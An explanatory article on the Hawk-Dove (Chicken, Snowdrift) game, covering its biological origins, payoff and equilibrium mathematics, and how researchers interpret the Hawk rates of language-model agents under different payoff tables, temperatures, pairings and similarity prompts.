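# The Hawk-Dove Game as a Test of Conflict Behaviour in AI Agents

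## The Hawk-Dove game and its use with AI agents

The Hawk-Dove game is a model from game theory of conflict between two players who want the same thing. Each player either escalates and risks a fight (Hawk) or gives way (Dove), without knowing what the other will do. Biologists devised the game in the early 1970s to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. Economists and political scientists call it Chicken. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, play the game and have counted how often they choose Hawk.

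Suppose two animals reach one piece of food at the same time. The food is worth V to the animal that eats it. If one attacks and the other backs off, the attacker gets V and the other gets nothing but is unhurt. If neither attacks, they share the food and each gets V/2. If both attack, they fight until one is injured. The winner gets V and the loser gets −C, where C is the harm from the injury. Evenly matched animals have an equal chance of winning, so a fight is worth (V−C)/2 to each on average.

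| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Hawk** | (V−C)/2 each | V for you, 0 for the other |
| **You play Dove** | 0 for you, V for the other | V/2 each |

A table like this is called a payoff matrix, and a payoff is what an outcome is worth to one player. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set the game out in this form, using D where the table has C, and measured payoffs as changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. Their Dove displays at its rival and retreats only if the rival escalates, so against another Dove it wins half the time.

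With V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks get −3 each, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4 and the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 2 each. Game theorists label these payoffs T (Hawk against Dove), R (Dove against Dove), S (Dove against Hawk) and P (Hawk against Hawk). The order T > R > S > P defines the game, and it holds whenever C is greater than V. If V is greater than C, a fight at even odds has a higher expected payoff than retreat, so there is no reason to play Dove.

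### Where the game came from

The game grew out of a puzzle about why animals show restraint in fights. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book, retells an observation by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz about cichlid fish. Rival males start with broadside displays, move on to tail beating, and then pull each other by the mouth. A male that starts the mouth-pulling a few seconds early finds its rival's flank unprotected, but it stops its thrust before its teeth touch. Lorenz thought that such restraint served the good of the species. But natural selection works mainly on individuals, and a fish that bit the flank should win more contests and leave more young.

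George Price, an American with no formal training in biology, answered that an animal that breaks the rules invites retaliation. He submitted a manuscript on the idea to the journal *Nature* in 1970. According to Sigmund's *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005), the British biologist John Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend it because it was far too long, then spent three months in Chicago and worked out the mathematics himself. In Web of Stories' interview *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith recalled inventing the Hawk-Dove game there during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were everyday political words. He then found that Price had never published the manuscript, tracked him down in London and wrote the paper with him.

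*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) simulated long contests rather than using the matrix above. The animals took turns, and at each move an animal could use a "conventional" tactic, use a "dangerous" one or retreat. Every pairing of five strategies was run 2,000 times, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury. Hawk, which always used dangerous tactics, averaged 80 points against Mouse, which never used them and fled from anyone who did. But Hawk averaged −19.5 against another Hawk, while Mouse averaged +19.5 against Hawk, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. The strategy that resisted invasion was Retaliator, which fought conventionally until attacked and then hit back. Maynard Smith called this kind of strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once it is common, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

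The two-action game is much easier to solve than the 1973 model, but it leaves out retaliation. In the 1973 model, escalating meant switching to dangerous tactics partway through a contest, after seeing how the opponent behaved, and the main result depended on the opponent's ability to respond in kind. In the two-action game, both players choose Hawk or Dove once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's move. Maynard Smith (1982) wrote in *The basic model*, a chapter of *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, that in 1973 he had been unaware of many of the assumptions he was making.

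### Chicken and Snowdrift

The game of Chicken has the same order of payoffs as Hawk-Dove but a different history. Two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Driving straight is Hawk and swerving is Dove. Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policy of the Cold War to this game, and political scientists have used it as a model of brinkmanship ever since. A textbook version gives 1 for winning, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −1,000 for a crash, so a crash is far worse relative to the prize than a fight over food usually is.

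In Snowdrift, a version that researchers on the evolution of cooperation favour, two drivers sit on either side of a drift that blocks the road. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home adds b to a driver's payoff, and clearing the drift subtracts c, split equally if both shovel. A driver who stays put while the other shovels gets b, two who shovel together get b − c/2 each, one who shovels alone gets b − c, and if nobody shovels, both get 0. As long as b is greater than c, the order is again T > R > S > P. EvoLudo, a website on evolutionary games, points out that the best action is to stay in the car if the other driver shovels and to shovel if the other stays. Papers on Snowdrift call shovelling "cooperate" and staying put "defect". These correspond to Dove and Hawk, although neither driver attacks the other.

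A game called Chicken can also lack the Hawk-Dove payoff order. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025), a study of language-model agents with different personality types, has a Hawk-Dove matrix with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which fits the order exactly (subtracting 1 from every entry gives the standard game with V = 2 and C = 4). Its separate "Chicken" matrix gives 10 to a driver who stays on course while the other swerves, 1 to the one who swerves, and 0 to both if they do the same thing. Two drivers who both swerve therefore do worse than a driver who swerves alone, so R is below S. Each player still wants to do the opposite of the other, but the players gain nothing from mutual restraint, so a rate of staying on course from this matrix is not comparable with a Hawk rate from the other.

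### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that can arise. A pure strategy always takes the same action in a given situation, while a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as playing Hawk 40% of the time. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a population can show such a mixture either because every animal varies its behaviour from contest to contest or because some animals always escalate and the rest never do. The same ambiguity affects an average over many prompts to a language model. A model that plays Hawk in 40% of all replies may be choosing at random each time, or it may always play Hawk on 40% of the prompts and never on the others.

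A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. With V = 4 and C = 10 as before, two Hawks are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to Dove and get 0 instead of −3. Two Doves are not in equilibrium either, because either could switch to Hawk and get 4 instead of 2. One Hawk and one Dove are in equilibrium, because the Hawk would drop from 4 to 2 by switching and the Dove from 0 to −3. Either player could be the Hawk, so two identical players have no basis for deciding who takes which role. In the symmetric solution, both randomize, playing Hawk with probability V/C (here 40%), which the next section derives.

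In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied two-player, two-choice game, defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does. In Hawk-Dove, a player does best by choosing Dove against Hawk and Hawk against Dove.

In classical game theory, clever players reason their way to an equilibrium, each assuming that the other is clever too. Maynard Smith did not need that assumption for animals, which he described in the interview as probably "as thick as two planks", because natural selection removes strategies that do badly. Neither argument applies to a language model without further evidence. Its training did not consist of contests over food in which the losers left fewer copies, and whether it reasons its way to an equilibrium has to be tested by experiment. The equilibrium is a reference point for measuring a model's behaviour, and a model that departs from it has not necessarily malfunctioned.

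### How a language model plays

To have a language model play the game, an experimenter gives it a prompt, a text that states the options and payoffs and asks for a choice. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a typical template. It begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that stays the same throughout, followed by the game with its payoffs from that player's side, the record of earlier rounds, and a request for a decision. The model can answer at once or write out some reasoning first. Only the last line of the template changes between these modes, so a difference in play between them cannot come from a different description of the game.

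Small changes in wording can still have a large effect on how a model plays. The system prompt in that template describes the model as "a rational agent playing a strategic game for real payoffs". For some games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the description also states the equilibrium. Playing an equilibrium stated in the prompt is much weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than working it out. Other experimenters try to remove such cues. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) calls defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B" and leaves out all moral language, though a model that tends to pick the first option would then look like a defector.

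For a language model, the payoffs are only numbers in the prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) takes its payoff matrix from an earlier experiment in which people could convert their points into money. It omits the conversion on the grounds that language models need no incentive to play. This makes the experiment cheap, but it also means that a model risks nothing outside the prompt by playing Hawk, whereas a person would risk some earnings.

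Play can be one-shot, with a single decision, or repeated. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses ten-round games in which both players see the full history. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses a hundred rounds, and when the same two players stay together, each new prompt lists every earlier choice and payoff. Repetition allows retaliation, which the two-action game left out. A player may choose Hawk in round six because its opponent chose Hawk in round five, and a total of Hawk choices over all rounds does not distinguish this from an unprovoked choice.

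The Hawk rate is the share of an agent's decisions that are Hawk, under a stated set of prompts and payoffs. If 37 of 100 valid replies are Hawk, the Hawk rate is 37%. If the replies are independent, chance alone creates an uncertainty of roughly ten percentage points either way, so this result would be compatible with a true rate of 30% or 40%. Rounds of a repeated game are not independent, and the uncertainty is often larger. The rate also depends on which replies count as valid. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* accepts only the letters B and Y, discards any other reply and asks again until it gets a valid one. Under such a rule, the Hawk rate would not show whether a model had refused to fight or proposed a compromise that was not on the list.

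The Hawk rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's replies. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score. The lower the temperature, τ, the more likely the model is to choose the token with the highest score. If the only possible tokens are Hawk and Dove, and Dove's score is higher by d, the probability of Hawk is 1/(1 + e^(d/τ)). For d = 1, that is about 27% at a temperature of 1 and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so Hawk never appears. The same model with the same prompt can therefore give quite different Hawk rates, which makes a rate hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported.

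The opponent may be a person, a simple program, a different model or a copy of the same model. Playing against a copy, called self-play, is convenient and suits the symmetric theory because the two players are identical. But at zero temperature, two copies that receive the same prompt will normally give the same reply, so they both fight or both give way and cannot reach the outcome with one Hawk and one Dove.

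Some researchers run large batteries of such games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a platform with 38 of them, each with its own payoffs, number of rounds and equilibrium prediction. Hawk-Dove is attractive because it concerns conflict and because theory predicts how often players will choose Hawk, which gives researchers a number to compare with the result. If a model plays Hawk in 60% of its replies where the equilibrium is 40%, researchers might call it aggressive and expect it to push harder than other models in a negotiation or escalate faster towards war in a simulated crisis. The following sections examine whether the Hawk rate supports such conclusions about an agent's behaviour in conflict.

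## How the prize and the cost of a fight set the expected Hawk rate

Whether Hawk pays depends on how often the opponent plays it. Call that probability q. A player who chooses Hawk gets into a fight with probability q and takes the whole prize with probability 1 − q, so Hawk earns on average

q(V − C)/2 + (1 − q)V.

A player who chooses Dove gets nothing from a Hawk and half the prize from a Dove, so Dove earns

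(1 − q)V/2.

Hawk's payoff minus Dove's is (V − qC)/2, which is positive when q is below V/C, zero when q equals V/C, and negative when q is above V/C. If both players choose Hawk with probability V/C, each gets the same expected payoff from either action, so neither can gain by changing. This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and it makes V/C the baseline for a Hawk rate.

The formula applies only when C is greater than V. If V is greater, V − qC stays positive even when q is 1, so Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that contestants will always escalate. If V and C are equal, Hawk and Dove score the same against an opponent who always plays Hawk, and Hawk scores better against any other opponent. With C fixed at 10, the expected Hawk rate is 10% for a prize of 1, 40% for a prize of 4, 90% for a prize of 9, and 100% for any prize of 10 or more. A model that always plays Hawk when V = 12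 and C = 10 matches the theory's prediction for any player trying to score points.

### What players earn at the baseline

With V = 4 and C = 10, the baseline Hawk rate is 0.4. At that rate, Hawk gets −3 in 40% of meetings and 4 in the other 60%, while Dove gets 0 in 40% and 2 in the other 60%, so both average 1.2. Both players choose Hawk in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, one chooses Hawk and the other Dove in 48%, and both choose Dove in 36%.

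If both players always chose Dove, each would earn 2, which is 0.8 more than at the mixed equilibrium. Injuries account for the whole difference, because the prize goes to somebody in every meeting and so adds 2 to each player's average however they behave. An injury takes 10 from the loser's payoff, or 5 per player on average, and fights occur in 16% of meetings, so injuries lower each player's average by 0.8. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2022) gives the general expressions for the mixed equilibrium, where fights occur with probability V²/C² and each player earns (1 − V/C)(V/2).

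Surprisingly, these expressions imply that a higher cost of injury raises each player's average payoff, provided that players adjust to the equilibrium. If the cost rises from 10 to 40 and the prize stays at 4, the baseline falls to 10%, fights fall to 1% of meetings, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.8. This happens because the frequency of fights is inversely proportional to the square of C, while the harm from each fight grows only in proportion to C.

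Both players would also earn more if they played Hawk less often than the equilibrium baseline. If both play Hawk at the same rate h, each earns V/2 − h²C/2 on average, which is highest when h is zero. In this game, two copies of a model that each play Hawk 20% of the time earn 1.8 each, compared with 1.2 at equilibrium. That 20% rate departs from equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the model plays badly against itself.

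### Why the baseline is stable

A Nash equilibrium rules out alternatives that do better. Biologists needed something stricter, because a mutant strategy that does equally well can still spread by luck. Maynard Smith and Price therefore gave the evolutionarily stable strategy a definition with a tie-break. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

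- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every opponent it meets plays I. If J does worse than I against those opponents, it dies out. If it does equally well, it may by chance become common enough that J-players often meet each other. Whether J keeps spreading then depends on whether I does better against J than J does against itself.

The V/C mix always needs the tie-break, because Hawk, Dove and every mixture of them earn the same against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability V/C. In a textbook example, *The Hawk–Dove Game*, the residents play Hawk half the time, and any invader earns exactly 1/4 on average against a resident, however often the invader itself plays Hawk.

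So the proof has to compare how the two strategies do against the invader. Write p\* for V/C, and let the invader play Hawk with probability q. Any strategy's payoff against this invader is what Dove would earn plus the strategy's own Hawk probability times Hawk's advantage, (V − qC)/2. The resident has Hawk probability p\* and the invader has q, so the resident's lead is

(p\* − q)(V − qC)/2.

Since V equals p\*C, the second bracket equals C(p\* − q), and the lead becomes

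(C/2)(p\* − q)².

This is positive for every q other than p\*, so no other Hawk rate can invade. The University of Helsinki's worked exercises, *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2013), give the same proof with four unspecified payoffs and also arrive at a squared difference.

Suppose that the animals in the example start playing Hawk 60% of the time. Dove's average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8, because there are fewer Doves to share with. Hawk's falls further, from 1.2 to −0.2, because a Hawk gains 4 when it meets a Dove but loses 3 on average when it fights another Hawk. A Dove that meets a Hawk retreats and gets nothing. Doves then leave more offspring than Hawks, and the share of Hawk play drops. If Hawk play falls to 20% instead, Hawk earns 2.6 and Dove 1.6, so the share of Hawk play rises again.

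The pressure is weak close to the baseline, because the lead depends on the square of the distance. A player at 40% leads one at 50% by only 0.05 points per meeting when each faces an opponent at 50%. *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* (Sun and Guo, 2026) argues from the same indifference that the mixed equilibrium is fragile. Its test is whether a predicted strategy is still a best reply when the true share of Hawks differs slightly from the predicted one. The mixed equilibrium in Hawk-Dove fails this test, because the best reply is to always play Hawk if opponents play it 38% of the time and to always play Dove if they play Hawk 42% of the time.

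This result is consistent with the stability proof. Selection pushes a population's average Hawk rate back towards V/C, but a single player with good reason to think its opponents are slightly off that average should play only Hawk or only Dove. A language model being tested is usually closer to the single player. Nothing in a one-shot prompt pushes its rate back towards V/C, and it may have a belief about its opponent that makes 0% or 100% the right answer.

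### What happens when players have more options

Maynard Smith and Parker stress that a strategy is an ESS only relative to a specified set of alternatives. The proof above covers every mixture of Hawk and Dove, but no other strategies. Once animals can respond to each other during a contest, Retaliator can be stable. Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975 that the same set of strategies has another stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. A Bully escalates but retreats if its opponent hits back. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

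Maynard Smith and Parker also solved a game with graded escalation. Each animal chooses the highest level of escalation it will accept. The contest rises to the lower of the two levels, and either animal may get hurt on the way. If neither does, the one that was willing to go further wins. If an injury costs more than the prize is worth, the stable strategy is again a mixture, now of all the levels, and animals accept less risk on average when injuries are worse.

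Graded escalation is much more destructive than the two-action game. For V = 4 and C = 10, the solution to the graded game implies that 40% of contests end in an injury and that the average payoff is zero, against 16% and 1.2 when the only choices are Hawk and Dove. Two Doves can share the prize safely, but in the graded game the more cautious animal gets nothing, so there is always an incentive to go slightly further than a cautious rival. V/C is therefore the expected Hawk rate only for the two-action game, and an experimenter who adds a "warn" or "partial strike" option to the prompt needs to work out a new baseline.

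### Individuals who mix and populations of fixed types

If opponents meet at random, 16% of meetings lead to fights and the average payoff is 1.2, whether every animal plays Hawk 40% of the time or 40% of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. In the second case, Hawks and Doves each earn 1.2 on average, so neither type spreads at the expense of the other.

Maynard Smith and Parker warn that their ESS conditions assume a mixed strategy can reproduce itself. If only pure strategies can reproduce, the conditions still work for two strategies, but with three or more they no longer determine whether the population is stable.

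An observer can tell the two populations apart only by watching the same individual more than once. An animal that has just played Hawk will play it again with 40% probability if it mixes, and with certainty if it is a fixed type.

The way models are paired also affects the results. Suppose 40% of a large pool of models always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. If the experimenter draws opponents at random from the pool, the results match the equilibrium. In self-play, each model plays a copy of itself, so 40% of the games are fights and the other 60% are between two Doves. The average payoff is then 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0. The pool's Hawk rate is exactly on the baseline in both experiments, but self-play produces two and a half times as many fights.

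### The baseline for any payoff table

Experimenters rarely state V and C. They give a model four payoffs, and the same reasoning turns those into a baseline. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability q, Hawk earns qP + (1 − q)T and Dove earns qS + (1 − q)R. Setting the two equal gives

q = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

T − R is a player's gain from playing Hawk instead of Dove against a Dove, and S − P is the gain from playing Dove instead of Hawk against a Hawk. In the standard game, T − R is V/2 and S − P is (C − V)/2, so the formula reduces to V/C.

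The formula gives a stable mix whenever T is greater than R and S is greater than P. If S falls below P, backing down is worse than fighting and Hawk is always the better choice. Maynard Smith and Price describe roughly this situation for a species whose members fight a single battle on which all their reproduction depends. They suggest penalizing retreat in such a species as heavily as serious injury, which makes all-out fighting the best strategy. In their own simulation, an animal that retreated unhurt lost nothing, because it could expect other chances to mate. A prompt that makes giving way look catastrophic can also make Hawk the better choice, without changing the size of the prize.

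The baseline depends only on the two differences. Adding the same number to all four payoffs leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying all four by the same positive number multiplies both differences by that number, which then cancels. A matrix with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −3 therefore has the same baseline as one with 1,400, 1,200, 1,000 and 700.

Experiments can test whether language models respect this. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, multiplied the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative change in five models' choices. That is reassuring, but defecting is the best choice in that game at any scale, so a model does not have to find the right mix of two actions. In Hawk-Dove, a model that reacts to the size of the numbers could more easily drift from the expected Hawk rate.

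Adding a bonus to both T and R, so that a player receives it whenever the opponent plays Dove, leaves T − R and the baseline unchanged. Kundu and colleagues made the equivalent change in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it should make no difference to a player who treats the opponent's choice as independent. Their prompts also told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. With the bonus, three of the five models started cooperating at much lower levels of similarity. In Hawk-Dove, if a model expects its choice to be correlated with its opponent's, it should expect the bonus to be more likely when it plays Dove.

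The derivation of V/C relies on the assumption that such models drop. It holds q fixed while the player changes its own action. Kundu and colleagues define an alternative equilibrium in which a player who considers switching expects the other to make the same switch with probability b. Applied to the standard Hawk-Dove game, their definition gives a Hawk probability of

(V/C)(1 − b)/(1 + b).

For V = 4 and C = 10, this is 40% when b is 0, about 13% when b is 0.5, and zero when b is 1. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way about a choice that one does not cause. In self-play, though, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so a Hawk rate far below V/C might reflect this kind of reasoning rather than a peaceful disposition.

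### Baselines for matrices that researchers have used

The baseline varies across three studies that gave language models a version of the game. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, used a Snowdrift game in which a lone defector earns 10 points. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, used a matrix they call Hawk-Dove. Kundu and colleagues included a game of Chicken with a crash worth −10. The table applies the general formula to these three games and to the two matrices from *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*.

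| Matrix | T | R | S | P | T − R | S − P | Baseline Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (V = 4, C = 10) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 3 | 2/5 (40%) |
| Lorè and Heydari, Snowdrift | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 (83%) |
| Mensfelt and colleagues, Hawk-Dove | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 (67%) |
| Kundu and colleagues, Chicken | 1 | 0 | −1 | −10 | 1 | 9 | 1/10 (10%) |
| *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Hawk-Dove | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
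| *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Chicken | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 (91%) |

Suppose a model plays Hawk in half of its replies to each of these prompts. Its Hawk rate would be 33 percentage points below the equilibrium baseline in Lorè and Heydari's Snowdrift and 17 points below it in Mensfelt and colleagues' game, but five times the baseline in Kundu and colleagues' Chicken, where playing Hawk means going straight. The same rate would look timid in the first two studies and reckless in the third, so comparing Hawk rates across studies means very little unless each rate is reported with its own baseline.

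A game's name does not indicate its baseline Hawk rate either. Two games called Chicken are at opposite ends of the table, because a crash costs 9 points more than swerving in one and only 1 point more in the other. In Lorè and Heydari's Snowdrift, mutual defection costs a player only 1 point more than cooperating alone, while defecting against a cooperator gains 5. At equilibrium both players would defect in 69% of games, far more often than the usual picture of two animals that mostly avoid a ruinous fight would suggest.

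The formula can also give a plausible defection rate for a game in which that rate is not a stable prediction. Lorè and Heydari compare their models with mixed equilibria in both Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other. With their Stag Hunt payoffs (T = 5, R = 10, S = 2, P = 3), both differences are negative, and the formula again gives a defection rate of 5/6. But the squared term in the stability proof now has a negative coefficient, so this rate is a tipping point. If slightly more than five-sixths of players defect, defecting has the higher payoff and the population moves further away from the mix. In Snowdrift, a surplus of defectors gives cooperation the higher payoff, which moves the population back towards the mix. Lorè and Heydari also note that a player who always picks the same action could be at an equilibrium in either game.

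Very low baselines make excessive caution hard to detect. At a true rate of 10%, ten independent replies will contain no Hawk about 35% of the time, so ten Doves in a row are poor evidence that a model is more cautious than the equilibrium. In the textbook version of Chicken where a crash has a payoff of −1,000, the baseline is one in a thousand. Even a thousand replies would contain no Hawk about 37% of the time, so a test of that size could hardly detect excessive caution, though it could detect recklessness.

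## What a Hawk choice can mean besides aggression

The V/C baseline assumes that both players care only about their own points, weigh gains and losses equally, treat each other's choices as independent and have no way of telling who should give way. A model that departs from any of these assumptions, or that misjudges its opponent, may play Hawk at a different rate without being aggressive. Here, an aggressive model is one that likes fighting or beating its opponent enough to give up points for it. Unless otherwise noted, the examples below use V = 4 and C = 10, so the baseline is 40%.

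### What the agent expects of its opponent

An agent's best reply switches from always Hawk to always Dove when it expects its opponent to play Hawk more than 40% of the time (see the previous section). Two agents that both try to maximise their points can therefore have Hawk rates of 100% and 0% simply because one expects its opponent to play Hawk 35% of the time and the other expects 45%.

An agent that expects to meet only Doves always plays Hawk. Language models might expect each other to play Dove, since developers train chatbots to be agreeable. A Hawk rate of 100% could therefore come from a model's belief that its opponents are peaceful.

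An agent that doesn't know what its opponent will do might assume that Hawk and Dove are equally likely. Under that assumption, Hawk earns 0.5 on average and Dove earns 1, so the agent would never play Hawk. If the prize rose from 4 to 6, Hawk would earn 0.5 more than Dove on average, and the agent would always play Hawk.

Misjudging the opponent can explain many bad choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's decisions with the best replies to simulated opponents. The decisions matched in 66.7% of the audited cases, and in 96.3% when the prompt supplied a correct belief about the opponent. GPT-5.4 could usually act on a correct belief, but it often failed to form one. In a Hawk-Dove experiment, the same failure could look like a preference for fighting or for giving way.

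### How much a loss counts

People often mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it, which psychologists call loss aversion. If both players count negative payoffs double, the −3 from a fight becomes −6 and the other payoffs stay the same. The gain from playing Dove against a Hawk rises from 3 to 6, while the gain from playing Hawk against a Dove is still 2. The baseline falls to 2/(2 + 6), or 25%.

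The result also depends on how the prompt presents the payoffs. If a fight is described as an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, doubling the loss makes a fight worth −8 on average, and the baseline is 20%. Adding 3 to every entry in the original table gives payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, none of which is negative. A player who counts only negative numbers as losses would then return to 40%, but one who counts anything less than the new payoff for retreating from a Hawk, which is 3, would stay at 25%.

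*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated loss-averse players in several games, including Chicken. The players were small computer programs rather than people or language models. Some followed prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, and weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The Chicken payoffs were 1, 0, −1 and −10, which give a baseline of 10% for going straight. Weighting the losses by 2.25 lowers that to about 5%, so one might expect these players to swerve more often.

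The simulation did not show this. One kind of player knew the payoffs and assumed that its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did. When two of these players met, both went straight and crashed every time. Each expected a payoff of 1 from going straight, because the other would swerve, and −1 from swerving, because the other would go straight. They compared only these two payoffs, so no amount of loss aversion could have prevented the crashes.

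Other players learned by trial and error. When they could remember the last two rounds, some pairs settled on fixed actions, while others played Hawk about 20% or 40% of the time, well above the baseline. In some pairings, applying prospect theory changed more than 7% of a learner's choices, but Waldner and colleagues found no correlation between such changes and the unexpected mixing. The learners also had shifting reference points and distorted probabilities, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of loss aversion. It does show that loss-averse agents can play Hawk more often than the ordinary equilibrium predicts.

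### Concern for the other player

An agent may also care about what happens to its opponent. If each player adds half of the other's payoff to its own, the four outcomes are worth 4 (Hawk against Dove), 3 (two Doves), 2 (Dove against Hawk) and −4.5 (two Hawks). Playing Hawk against a Dove now gains only 1, while playing Dove against a Hawk gains 6.5. The baseline falls to 1/7.5, or about 13%. For any weight w on the other's payoff, it is

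(V/C)(1 − w)/(1 + w),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

A negative weight describes a player who wants the opponent to do badly, which comes closest to what people usually mean by aggression. If both players subtract a fifth of the other's payoff from their own, the baseline rises to 60%. If they subtract more than three-sevenths, Hawk is always the better choice. But a selfish agent also chooses Hawk if it expects its opponent to play Dove.

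Many prompts tell the model to maximize its own points. A low Hawk rate under that instruction could mean that the model still gives weight to the other player's points, or that it predicts playing Dove will earn it more.

### Playing against a copy

Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt may well play Hawk at the same rate. If both are sure of this, even a player who cares only about its own points should always play Dove, because at equal rates each player earns the most when neither plays Hawk.

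Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, turned this reasoning into a general solution for symmetric games, the co-action equilibrium. Each player chooses the strategy that would earn it the most if the other chose the same strategy. The strategy can be to pick between actions at random, so the players may still act differently. In Chicken, the solution is to give way every time as long as two players who give way earn at least as much in total as one who gives way and one who doesn't (2R ≥ T + S). Hawk-Dove just meets this condition, because a Hawk and a Dove together earn V, the same total as two Doves.

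The answer is different for other payoff tables. In Lorè and Heydari's Snowdrift, the two players earn a total of 13 (T + S) when one defects and the other cooperates, but only 10 (2R) when both cooperate. Even players who are certain that they think alike should therefore defect 25% of the time (the co-action rate), compared with 83% at the Nash equilibrium.

The standard objection, which the game theorist Ken Binmore set out at length, is that this reasoning covers only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, and so replaces two individual choices with a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that their players can randomise between Hawk and Dove, so all four outcomes remain possible. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because a player who changes its own probabilities can't make the other player change too. The assumption that both players use the same probabilities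 is easier to defend for two copies of one program with identical prompts, since the same computation determines both players' probabilities.

Most pairs of players are neither identical nor completely independent. Kundu and colleagues cover the cases in between with the b-similarity equilibrium, described in the previous section, where b is the probability that the opponent makes the same switch. It is the Nash equilibrium when b is 0 and the best strategy both players could share when b is 1.

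To derive its formula for Hawk-Dove, suppose that both players play Hawk at rate p and one considers a slightly higher rate. For each unit of increase, its own additional Hawk play earns (V − pC)/2. If the opponent's rate rises as well, that costs the player (V + pC)/2, and this happens with probability b. The gain and the expected cost are equal when V − pC = b(V + pC), which gives

p = (V/C)(1 − b)/(1 + b).

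This is the formula for concern for the other player, with b in place of w. Two players who each give half weight to the other's payoff play Hawk about 13% of the time, and so do two selfish players who each believe there is a 50% chance that the other will switch with them. Changing V and C together for both players can't distinguish the two explanations, because the formulas give the same result for every V and C.

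#### How models responded to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten replies for each setting at a temperature of 1. Each reply had to give a probability for every action, which let a model state a mixed strategy directly but didn't show whether it could carry one out.

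Most of the experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the theory predicts a switch from defection to cooperation at a similarity of 50%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six models defected every time at a similarity score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at the highest scores. The older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

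The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another language model sort the reasons into 17 categories. The player's own payoff was an important reason at every score. As the score rose, the models more often argued that similar players will reach the same decision, in up to 96% of replies. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The written reasons may not be what caused the choices, and the models had been prompted to maximize their own points. Still, the reasons fit the idea of playing against a copy better than they fit altruism.

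Five of the models also played Chicken, with the same payoffs that Waldner and colleagues used. Without a similarity score, most of them gave the Nash mix, going straight with a probability of 10%. So playing against a similar model doesn't seem to trigger this reasoning unless the prompt mentions similarity. When given a score, models usually swerved with certainty. The b-similarity equilibrium predicts a more gradual change, with the probability of going straight falling to 8% at a score of 10% and 3% at a score of 50%.

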